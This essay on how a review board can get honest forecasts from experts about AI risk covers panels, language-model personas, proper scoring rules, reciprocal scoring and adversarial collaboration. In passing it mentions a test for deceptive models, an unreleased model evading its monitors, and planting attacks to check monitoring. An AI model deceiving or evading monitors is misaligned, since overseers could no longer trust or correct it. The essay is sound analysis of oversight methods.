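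Participants in forecasting tournaments have given far lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 than the panel did, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournaments asked about a much larger disaster, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so the gap is not a good measure of the panel's alarm. The panel's threshold, a loss of $100 billion, was far lower. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion and raised it because, on existing estimates, current damage was already above that. The study is better evidence of which risks worry these specialists most than of how likely any catastrophe is.

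### Nine experts on ransomware

Smaller panels can ask more precise questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

The researchers split the risk into parts: how many groups attempt such attacks, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. They gave the experts estimates for a world without useful AI and asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason. The researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Between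 the two rounds, forecasters with strong records led an online discussion of the main disagreements.

Murray and colleagues then looked at how the experts handled disagreement. An expert whose answer is far from those of eight other specialists should probably be less sure of it and give a wider range. The researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts became much less certain when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

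A board could run the same check to find panellists who are both isolated and very sure of themselves, but it would still have to ask why. Such a person may have inside knowledge or a stake in the outcome. As Murray and colleagues point out, all nine experts might also be far from the truth.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 1. That limit also restricts manipulation. On a panel of nine, one person can move an average probability by at most 0.11, but can move an average cost by any amount. Murray and colleagues gave each expert equal weight when they combined the estimates into a total. The mean of the resulting distribution lay above the middle half of the values, as happens when a small share of them are very high.

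Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts had many questions to answer, so carelessness is the most likely explanation, but a published average would have hidden both cases.

A bias shared by all nine participants wouldn't show up in the data. Cybersecurity professionals often work for firms that sell protection, and someone who thinks AI makes little difference to crime may be less inclined to spend weeks estimating its effect. Two rounds and a well-run discussion can't add the views of the 34 people who didn't take part.

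### Filling the panel with language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, note that three rounds typically take three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. They have therefore tried using language models as panellists, as have Murray and colleagues in a paper that Fritz co-wrote. Each model receives a description of an invented expert, or *persona*, such as a threat analyst who used to work in intelligence, and answers in that role.

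Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five such experts and compared their estimates with those of the nine humans. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the calculation, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the personas'.

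The personas' estimates varied less than the humans' did, and a second round did not noticeably improve them. The personas sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help less than a weaker one, although the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues still used personas for their other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

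Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. The true risks are unknown, so they began with a quantity they could check, which was how often AI agents succeed at the tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

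When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 or below, so the models were using what they knew about particular agents, as an expert should. But estimating one AI's test score from other AIs' test scores is much easier than estimating what criminals will do with that AI. These tests also used a single round without feedback, so they are evidence about the models' first answers, not about Delphi. The personas also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

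Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies that had used human experts. In one, about AI's help in writing malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In another, on melting ice sheets, both models' central estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts'. Agreement between a model and the experts would not show that either was right, and a model trained on the experts' writings might repeat their mistakes.

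The third was the ransomware study, where the models' first estimates of the ransom were far too low. The briefing gave the typical payment as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. Most of the personas multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, which would have taken weeks with a human panel, and GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median.

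Easy repetition also lets an organiser with a stake in the result influence it. A developer that wants a low estimate of risk could try 20 defensible wordings and publish the lowest figure. Lorenz and Fritz had a good reason to change their question, but they looked for the ambiguity because the answer disagreed with the humans'. A regulator that accepts such estimates should probably set the wording and the number of runs beforehand, or insist on seeing every run.

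A language model has no shares or old friendships to protect, so it lacks the stakes that worry the board most in its human candidates. But every persona run on the same model is likely to share that model's biases. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points and then by 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one panellist than to five, and taking their median offers almost no protection against a shared bias. A board that wanted independent opinions would need models from several companies, preferably excluding the company whose system it is reviewing.

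## Paying for honest probabilities

Anonymity doesn't change what a reviewer gains from the verdict. The employee on the board's list, for example, still owns her shares. The board could instead pay reviewers for accuracy and try to make honesty worth more to them than getting the verdict they want.

### Why the Brier rule rewards honesty

Let *p* be the probability a reviewer believes, *r* the probability she reports, and *x* the outcome, which is 1 if the deception test passes its trial and 0 if it fails. (From here on, *b* is the size of a stake, not a belief.) The board pays her

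*a*(1 − (*x* − *r*)²)

which is *a* times one minus her Brier score. She thinks the test will pass with probability *p*, so she expects

*a*[1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *a*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and lowers her payment otherwise. If she cares only about the payment, she does best by reporting what she believes.

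Suppose *a* is $100 and the co-author believes the probability is 0.55. He can expect $75.25 if he says 0.55 and $69 if he says 0.80, so overstating costs him $6.25. The cost grows with the square of the gap between what he says and what he believes, so small overstatements cost him very little. Saying 0.60 would cost him only 25 cents.

Reviewers also need a reason to do research. Every proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that some reward research more than others. Under the $100 rule, a reviewer who knows only that 40% of tests like this one pass expects $76. If she thinks the real chance is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, and a month of study would tell her which, she expects $85 if she does the study. Few people will work for a month for an extra $9, so the board would also have to pay for her time.

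### Adding a stake

The co-author wants his friend to get the grant. Suppose the board funds the project by lottery, with a chance equal to the probability he reports, and that the grant is worth *b* = $40 to him. His outside gain is then *b* × *r*, and he chooses *r* to maximise

*a*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²] + *br*

Raising the report slightly gains him *b* per unit and costs him 2*a*(*r* − *p*) per unit. He stops where the two are equal, at

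*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*a*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 40, he overstates by 0.20. He believes 0.55 and says 0.75, which loses him $4 in payment and gains him $8 from the better chance of a grant. The rival loses if the project gets funded, so his *b* is negative and he understates by the same formula.

To hold the error to 0.02, the board needs *a* = *b*/0.04, or 25 times the stake. For the co-author that is $1,000, which a board might reasonably pay for a review. But if the employee would lose $400,000 on her shares when the verdict went against her company, the board would need *a* to be $10 million, and she would expect about $7.5 million for a single forecast. The board could charge her a flat fee to get most of that back, but she would still be gambling with millions of dollars. A report of 0.9 would pay her $9.9 million if the test passed and $1.9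 million if it failed. That $8 million difference would also give her a strong reason to interfere with the trial.

If the board averages nine reviewers' answers, each reviewer has a ninth as much influence, so *a* could fall to about $1.1 million per reviewer. But if the board doesn't know who has a stake, it has to offer all nine the same terms, which brings the total back to $10 million.

Most boards don't use lotteries. If this one funds any project with a reported probability of at least 0.6, a co-author who believes the probability is 0.55 can report 0.60, lose 25 cents and gain the full $40. Even if he thought the test had no chance, reporting 0.60 would cost him only $36. If *a* were raised to $1,000, he would still gain by lying whenever he believed the probability was between 0.40 and 0.60. A board with a known threshold should be suspicious if many reports fall just above it.

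### Deducting the stake from the fee

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposed a way to remove an expert's motive to misreport instead of paying enough to outweigh it. He imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, depending on the weather forecast. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it, so she has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier would pay her by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. If the mayor rents the hall, the kickback comes off her fee, so her total depends only on her accuracy.

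The board could likewise deduct $40 from the co-author's fee if it funds his friend. The deduction would cancel the $40 worth of satisfaction he would gain, so his best report would again be 0.55. Boutilier proves that honesty is the best policy for an expert with a stake only if the payment takes this form, a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision.

To use this payment rule, the board must know what each decision is worth to the expert under each outcome. That is hard even for the employee, whose shares could move in either direction if the board funds the test. But the board can keep its threshold secret. It only has to promise to reduce her payment by whatever she gains from its decision, and let her see the decision afterwards.

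A wrong estimate of the stake brings back the misreporting. If the board funds by lottery and deducts for a $40 stake when the real one is $50, the co-author overstates the probability by 0.05. If he has quietly fallen out with his friend and no longer has a stake, the same deduction makes him understate it by 0.20. Asking him about his stake doesn't help much, because he keeps more of his fee if he declares a smaller one.

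With a fixed threshold, $10 of undeducted stake gives the expert reason to overstate his probability by up to 0.32 to reach it. Boutilier points out that a lie hurts the decision-maker only if it changes the decision, and that the decision-maker is nearly indifferent at a well-chosen threshold, since a project with a 0.58 chance of success is almost as good as one with 0.60. He therefore suggests making the penalties steepest around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm. Keeping the threshold secret also weakens the motive to lie but does not remove it.

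The expert also has to agree to take part. The employee might do better by refusing to forecast and hoping that the board decides her way. Boutilier calculates that, to rule this out, the board may have to offer her as much as the difference between the best and worst decision for her, which is again $400,000. He concludes that decision-makers should use experts who share their goals, whose stakes are small compared with the decision, or who can be required to answer. A developer can require forecasts from its staff, but an outside board usually can't. The board also can't easily work out how much money would offset a friendship or ten years' loyalty to a rival method.

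### Prizes for the best forecaster

Payments proportional to a score are rare outside laboratories. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that most organisers rank forecasters by score and reward only those at the top. A single large prize is cheaper to administer and attracts more attention, but it means that a proper scoring rule no longer ensures that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities.

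Suppose two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the better score. One believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the other believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks her chance of winning is 20%. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance is 80%. The prize therefore gives her a reason to exaggerate even though she has no stake in the event.

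Real competitors do think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Reputation can have the same effect without a formal prize. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) explains that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so forecasters may exaggerate for the chance to be the only one who was right. They are less likely to win, but they stand out more if they do. A reviewer who says that a celebrated safety method will certainly fail is in this position. If the method merely disappoints, few people will remember his prediction, but if it fails spectacularly, he will get many conference invitations.

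Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. They use a lottery instead. With *n* forecasters and Brier-based scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of the prize is

(1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / *n*

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she has the best chance of winning when she maximises her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

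That rewards honesty, but only weakly, since the difference is about one percentage point, and the better forecaster often loses. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about another. Questions about AI often fail this condition, because a surprising advance can change the answers to dozens at once.

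Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which an average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. They respond that better ways of combining forecasts regularly beat a simple average and can make use of honest reports. The board also has reason to prefer honest forecasts because it wants to compare reviewers with each other.

A lottery also doesn't stop an outside stake from distorting a reviewer's reported probability. A $900 lottery among nine reviewers gives each the same incentive as a direct payment with *a* = $100, so the co-author with his $40 stake would still overstate by 0.20.

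### What unpaid advice can convey

Many reviewers get a flat fee or nothing, and nobody scores them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when such an adviser's interests differ from the decision-maker's, he reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In the usual example, the adviser knows a number that was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the adviser is the co-author, the number is the deception test's chance of passing, and the board sets the grant in proportion to it. The co-author always wants the board to act as though the chance were 0.1 higher than it is. Both he and the board mind a large error in the grant much more than a small one.

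If the board believed the reviewer's exact figures, he would add 0.1 to them. A board that expected this would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and eventually the board could learn nothing from his figures. But he can still credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose the board takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above 0.3, and acts on the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. If he believes 0.2, he wants the board to act on 0.3. "Low" is 0.15 below that and "high" is 0.35 above it, so he truthfully says "low". The boundary is 0.3 because at that belief he wants the board to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

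In general the boundary between two ranges is at

½ − 2*d*

where *d* is the gap between what he wants and what the board wants. If *d* is 0.25 or more, no boundary is left and his advice conveys nothing. If *d* is only 0.02, he can distinguish up to five ranges, with widths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 from bottom to top. A mildly biased friend's bad news is therefore quite specific, while his good news covers everything above 0.64.

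These are upper limits, since the board might ignore him altogether. They hold only if he doesn't want the grant to be *too* large, perhaps because an expensive failure would embarrass his friend. A reviewer who wants as much money as possible for the project, whatever its merits, would say "high" every time. The same goes for a shareholder who wants a system approved however dangerous it is, although very few people are that single-minded.

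*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert can reveal less to a board that has some evidence of its own. A plausible reason is that the board's evidence will partly correct an exaggeration, so the expert worries less about going too far. The board may still end up better informed overall if its own evidence is more informative than the detail the expert withholds.

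### Scoring answers against other answers

A scoring rule can't be applied until the outcome is known, and some of the questions that matter most to a regulator won't be settled for decades, if ever. Two methods instead pay people according to other people's answers.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is

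ln(actual share / typical predicted share)

with a separate reward for accurate predictions. Suppose the board asks many specialists whether the deception test will still work on the models of 2040. Of these, 40% say yes. The people who say yes predicted on average that 34% would agree with them, while those who say no predicted that 22% would say yes. The typical prediction for "yes" is then about 26% (the method uses a geometric average), and for "no" about 73%. A "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.26) = 0.43, and a "no" scores ln(0.60/0.73) = −0.20.

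Respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the test convincing expects that opinion to be more common than a sceptic does. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common it is, so reporting it is her best choice. The argument holds only if there are many respondents who start from the same assumptions about the field and expect each other to be honest.

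*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method in several studies, mostly with questions about what people recognised. A later experiment with large online samples found that the method made survey answers more honest. These results are encouraging for getting people to admit what they think or don't know, but they don't show that answers to a question about 2040 would be right, since people can honestly report a mistaken belief.

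*Reciprocal scoring* is a simpler method, in which an organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to aim for accuracy too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and two co-authors, recommends the method for questions about human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly to be useful.

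In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers arrived within weeks. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, earthquakes and Covid-19 cases. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to the five whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

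The two groups with a reason to be accurate did about equally well, and both beat the control group. On the main scale, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. When Karger and colleagues scored people's whole ranges instead of their best guesses, Brier scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage. Prizes for the top five reward exaggeration, so the comparison isn't quite with a proper scoring rule. More importantly, participants had little reason to want a particular number of earthquakes.

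Karger and colleagues then tried reciprocal scoring on questions that could never have a definite answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

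Agreement between the teams didn't prove that their forecasts were accurate, because both teams could make the same error. They did so when they forecast the number of deaths without any new policy, which could be checked against actual deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September.

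Seven of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### Rewarding a shared bias

Reciprocal scoring can reward reviewers for sharing a bias. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.4 for the deception test, but most members of both groups come from the same school of thought and believe 0.7. Under the Brier-style payment with *a* = $100, a reviewer who says 0.7 gets $100, while one who follows the evidence and says 0.4 gets $100 × (1 − 0.3²) = $91.

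The Bayesian truth serum has a similar weakness. Its payments don't penalise sincere bias, and a group of friends could cheat by agreeing to answer "yes" while predicting that hardly anyone will. Their answer would then be more common than predicted, so they would all score well.

Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should choose forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has a reason to expect the others to be biased. That is a good answer for elections or oil prices, but it is less reassuring for AI. Superforecasters with strong records all but ruled out an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two groups of them could have rewarded each other well for that forecast until an AI reached the standard.

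Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues would solve this with large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if the developer's employee has watched an unreleased model evade its monitors and has signed a confidentiality agreement, the other team has almost no chance of finding out. The payment then gives her a reason to forecast as if she had never seen it, even though the board probably invited her because she sees such things.

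People can also agree on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who win a prize only if their estimates of pandemic deaths match. All three could say zero, or a figure from a quick search, and none would gain by doing the research alone. The problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work. In AI safety, the convenient figure might be the average from a well-known survey. Two friends in different groups could also compare answers, which would be hard to prevent in a small field.

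A reviewer who cares about the verdict still has a stake in it. If the co-author expects the other group's median to be 0.55, he faces the same choice as before and says 0.75, because changing the target he is paid to hit doesn't change the $40 he gets from missing it.

### When the board says no

In Boutilier's example, everyone sees the weekend's weather whether the mayor books the park or the hall. But if the board rejects a research proposal such as the deception test, nobody runs the trial or finds out whether the test would have passed.

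Paying reviewers only when a trial takes place can make them misreport even if they have no outside stake. Suppose the board funds projects rated 0.6 or above and pays a Brier-style fee of up to $100 after each trial. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.55 gets nothing if she reports it honestly, but expects $75 if she says 0.60. If the board instead fined reviewers for their errors, someone who believed 0.65 would expect a fine of about $23 for reporting honestly, and could avoid it by saying 0.59 so that the project wasn't funded.

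The board can repair this by paying only for improvement on its own threshold, much as the contract that screened out ignorant reviewers paid for improvement on a known success rate. The payment for a funded project is

*a*[(*x* − 0.6)² − (*x* − *r*)²]

and for a rejected one it is zero. The reviewer who believes 0.55 now expects to lose money on any report above 0.60, so she has no reason to push the project through. But a rival who believes 0.7 expects only $1 from honesty. He can say 0.1 instead, give up the dollar, and be sure that no trial will ever contradict him.

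To hold a reviewer to account for a low report, the board could fund a few rejected projects at random. If it funded one in 100 of them and multiplied the payments to those projects' reviewers by 100, a low report would earn the same on average as if every project had gone ahead. For a fund the size of AISI's, that would mean about seven extra projects. The board could also follow rejected proposals that found money elsewhere, which costs almost nothing, though other funders will have picked the better ones.

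A regulator can't do the same with systems that its reviewers call dangerous. If it blocks a system, nobody can show that the system would have been safe, but if it approves a system that then causes a disaster, everyone who supported approving it would be disgraced. Reviewers who mainly want to protect their reputations therefore have a reason to overstate the danger, while those with shares in the developer have a reason to understate it.

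Even an honest answer can mislead if the question assumes a decision. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die with and without a government mask mandate. A forecaster may think that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who puts the risk from an AI system at 0.1% "if the regulator approves it" may likewise mean that a competent regulator would approve only a safe system. A regulator that took the 0.1% as a reason to approve would be relying on a forecast that already assumed its judgement was good.

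Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. A regulator could similarly ask experts to estimate the risk if it approved the system tomorrow, whatever the evidence then showed. If it went on to reject the system, there would be no outcome to check the estimates against, so it could score them only against each other.

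## Setting opposed experts against each other

A regulator that blocks a system never finds out whether its reviewers overstated the danger, so it can't pay them for accuracy. It can still ask someone who wants the opposite verdict to look for the reviewers' mistakes. *Adversarial elicitation* is any procedure in which experts with opposed views or interests test each other's claims. In *advocacy*, each side argues for its own verdict before a judge, as lawyers do in court. In an *adversarial collaboration*, the opponents agree in advance on a test and what its results would mean. A *proponent-evaluator panel* lets people with a favoured answer argue for it, but leaves the estimate to others, who must consider every answer.

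### Why a board might hire two partisans

The economic case for advocates is mostly about effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who can pay investigators only according to the decision she makes. Suppose the board can fund the deception test in full, reject it, or pay for a small pilot. It funds the test if it has seen only reasons in favour, rejects it if it has seen only reasons against, and pays for the pilot if it has seen both or neither. Looking for reasons on one side takes a reviewer $100 worth of effort and succeeds half the time.

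If the board hires one reviewer to look for reasons on both sides, it shouldn't pay him when it chooses a pilot, because it would choose the pilot if he did nothing. So it pays him only when it funds or rejects the test. If he looks on one side, he has a 50% chance of getting paid. If he looks on both, the chance is still 50%, because he gets paid only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs him $100 and gains him nothing. And if he did find reasons on both sides, he could hide those on one side and collect his fee.

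The board could hire two advocates, paying one only if it funds the test and the other only if it rejects the test. Each wins when his search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 25% of the time. A $400 prize is therefore worth $100 to each on average, which just covers the effort, so a larger prize gives both a reason to search. The board pays about $200 in total on average and hears about both sides.

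If a board could pay for each piece of evidence on either side, a single reviewer could search for evidence both for and against a proposal. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to payments for information, finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. One likely reason is that partisans already want to win. The rival researcher on the board's list, for example, would probably look for flaws in the deception test without being paid.

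### When interested parties reveal the facts

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser can say anything. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties whose information the decision-maker can verify, so they can withhold facts but can't invent them.

A sceptical decision-maker may then not need a second party. If a regulator knows that a developer has run ten tests of its monitoring system, it can treat any result it hasn't seen as a failure. The developer will then publish every pass, and hiding a failure won't help. But if the regulator doesn't know there were ten tests, the developer can publish seven passes and never mention the three failures.

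A critic who knows about a system's failures and wants it blocked will mention them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can make up for a decision-maker being naive or poorly informed if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that it doesn't generally do so.

### Do the premises hold in AI safety?

The case for using advocates depends on their interests being opposed. The co-author and the rival disagree about whether the board should fund the deception test. But both would gain if the board spent more on detecting deception, so neither is likely to argue that the whole line of research is a waste of money. A developer and a safety researcher who warns about its models may also both benefit if people think the models are extremely capable. In such cases, the board needs someone else to make the arguments that neither side wants to make.

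The parties also need *checkable evidence*, such as the number of deceptive models a detector caught. Two advocates who argue about a 0.01% chance of catastrophe may only be trading opinions, because that figure can't be checked. Evidence can still be useful if it's possible to fake. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal system in which evidence is easier or harder to produce depending on how a party has behaved. A developer whose monitoring works can easily let outsiders plant 100 attacks and count how many the monitoring catches, while a developer whose monitoring doesn't work would have to rig the exercise. However, the model is about deterring bad behaviour, and evidence that is good for deterrence may be less good for finding the truth.

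*Equal resources* matter because a judge hears only what each side has found. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a system, and there is one good argument for approval and one against. The developer's large staff have a 90% chance of finding the argument for, and a critic working alone has a 20% chance of finding the argument against. There is a 72% chance that the regulator hears only the argument for approval, even though the evidence is balanced. A regulator that knows about the imbalance in resources can give the critic's silence less weight, but it still won't know what he missed.

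Setting opposed experts against each other works badly when a developer seeks approval, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A critic can't disclose a failed test he has never heard of. The regulator could give him the same files as the developer's own experts, much as Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report. It could also require developers to register their tests before running them, so that it knows which results are missing. Research proposals are better suited to this approach, since a rival can usually read the earlier papers and may have tried something similar.

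Finally, the method needs a *competent judge*. A board that can't follow the technical dispute may reward whoever argues better. It can reduce this risk by asking both sides to write down their arguments and name the fact that would settle each disagreement, but it still needs someone who can tell whether that fact is relevant.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

An expert witness's partisanship is harder to judge than a lawyer's, because one side hires the expert but the expert is supposed to be objective. In real trials, the two sides' experts may disagree only because lawyers look for experts who already support their case. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie got around this by deceiving experienced forensic experts. He attracted them by offering free training, then had them work on what they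 thought was a real case.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others to believe that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, requires judgements about matters such as remorse. The Static-99R mostly records facts such as age and past convictions.

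Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The effect was greater on the checklist of traits, where the experts had more room for judgement.

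Murrie and colleagues describe this effect in some experts, so it doesn't mean that every expert hired by one side is biased. But the biased ones may not know it. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, and the experts still did not think they were biased.

The experts in Murrie's experiment had no financial stake in the prosecution's success and no history with it, but believing that they worked for one side was enough to tilt their scores toward that side. A developer that pays an outside expert a flat fee to review its safety case may therefore still get a review that leans in its favour, although reviewing a safety case is a rather different task from scoring offenders. The developer can also choose the expert, which adds the selection effect that Murrie designed his experiment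 to remove.

If both sides hire experts, their biases may offset each other. For example, if the evidence warrants a rating of 0.4, reports of 0.5 and 0.3 average to the correct value. But if only the developer can afford an expert, the regulator sees only the 0.5. Another possible precaution is to ask hired experts for things they can count, such as the number of planted attacks that got past a monitor, before asking how safe the system seems.

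### Agreeing on the test first

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The scientists first have to agree on what their words mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, of whether political conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. The researchers defined rigidity as changing one's beliefs less in response to evidence, and they registered their plans before collecting data.

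For the deception test, the co-author and the rival would design the trial together. The rival might insist that the people training the deceptive models know how the detector works. The co-author might want proof that those models really deceive rather than make mistakes. Each would also write down and sign what he would conclude from a pass or a failure. The loser might still complain, but the board could compare his complaint with his signed statement.

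The trial takes two years, so the board might look for an earlier *crux*, a question whose answer would change the experts' estimates. Suppose the co-author honestly gives the deception test a 55% chance of passing and the rival gives it 35%. They consider a small pilot that both think has a 50% chance of success.

| | Co-author | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| If the pilot succeeds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
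| If the pilot fails | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Both men would learn a lot from this pilot, but on average it would leave them just as far apart. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to his present estimate. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, finding out whether it happened can't reduce the gap between them on average.

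A pilot can narrow the experts' disagreement much more if they expect different results from it. Suppose the co-author gives another pilot an 80% chance of success, and would move their estimate for the proposal to 0.60 if the pilot succeeded and 0.35 if it failed. The rival gives the pilot only a 20% chance, and would move to 0.55 if it succeeded and 0.30 if it failed. Either result would shrink the gap between their estimates to 0.05. The board should therefore ask the two experts which near-term results they disagree about most, and then check that those results would change their minds.

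### Superforecasters against AI specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opposed experts together to discuss the risk of human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields related to the risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives favoured accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Organisers can't directly reward accuracy on a question about 2100, so they need other methods, such as reciprocal scoring.

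The discussion hardly brought the groups closer on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers thought the participants spent too little time on the arguments, or that the tournament lacked experts who could make the case for worrying about AI.

The Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers recruited nine superforecasters and two domain experts as "sceptics", all of whom had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They chose these 11 for their good reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to give an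 existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They began recruiting this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the project.

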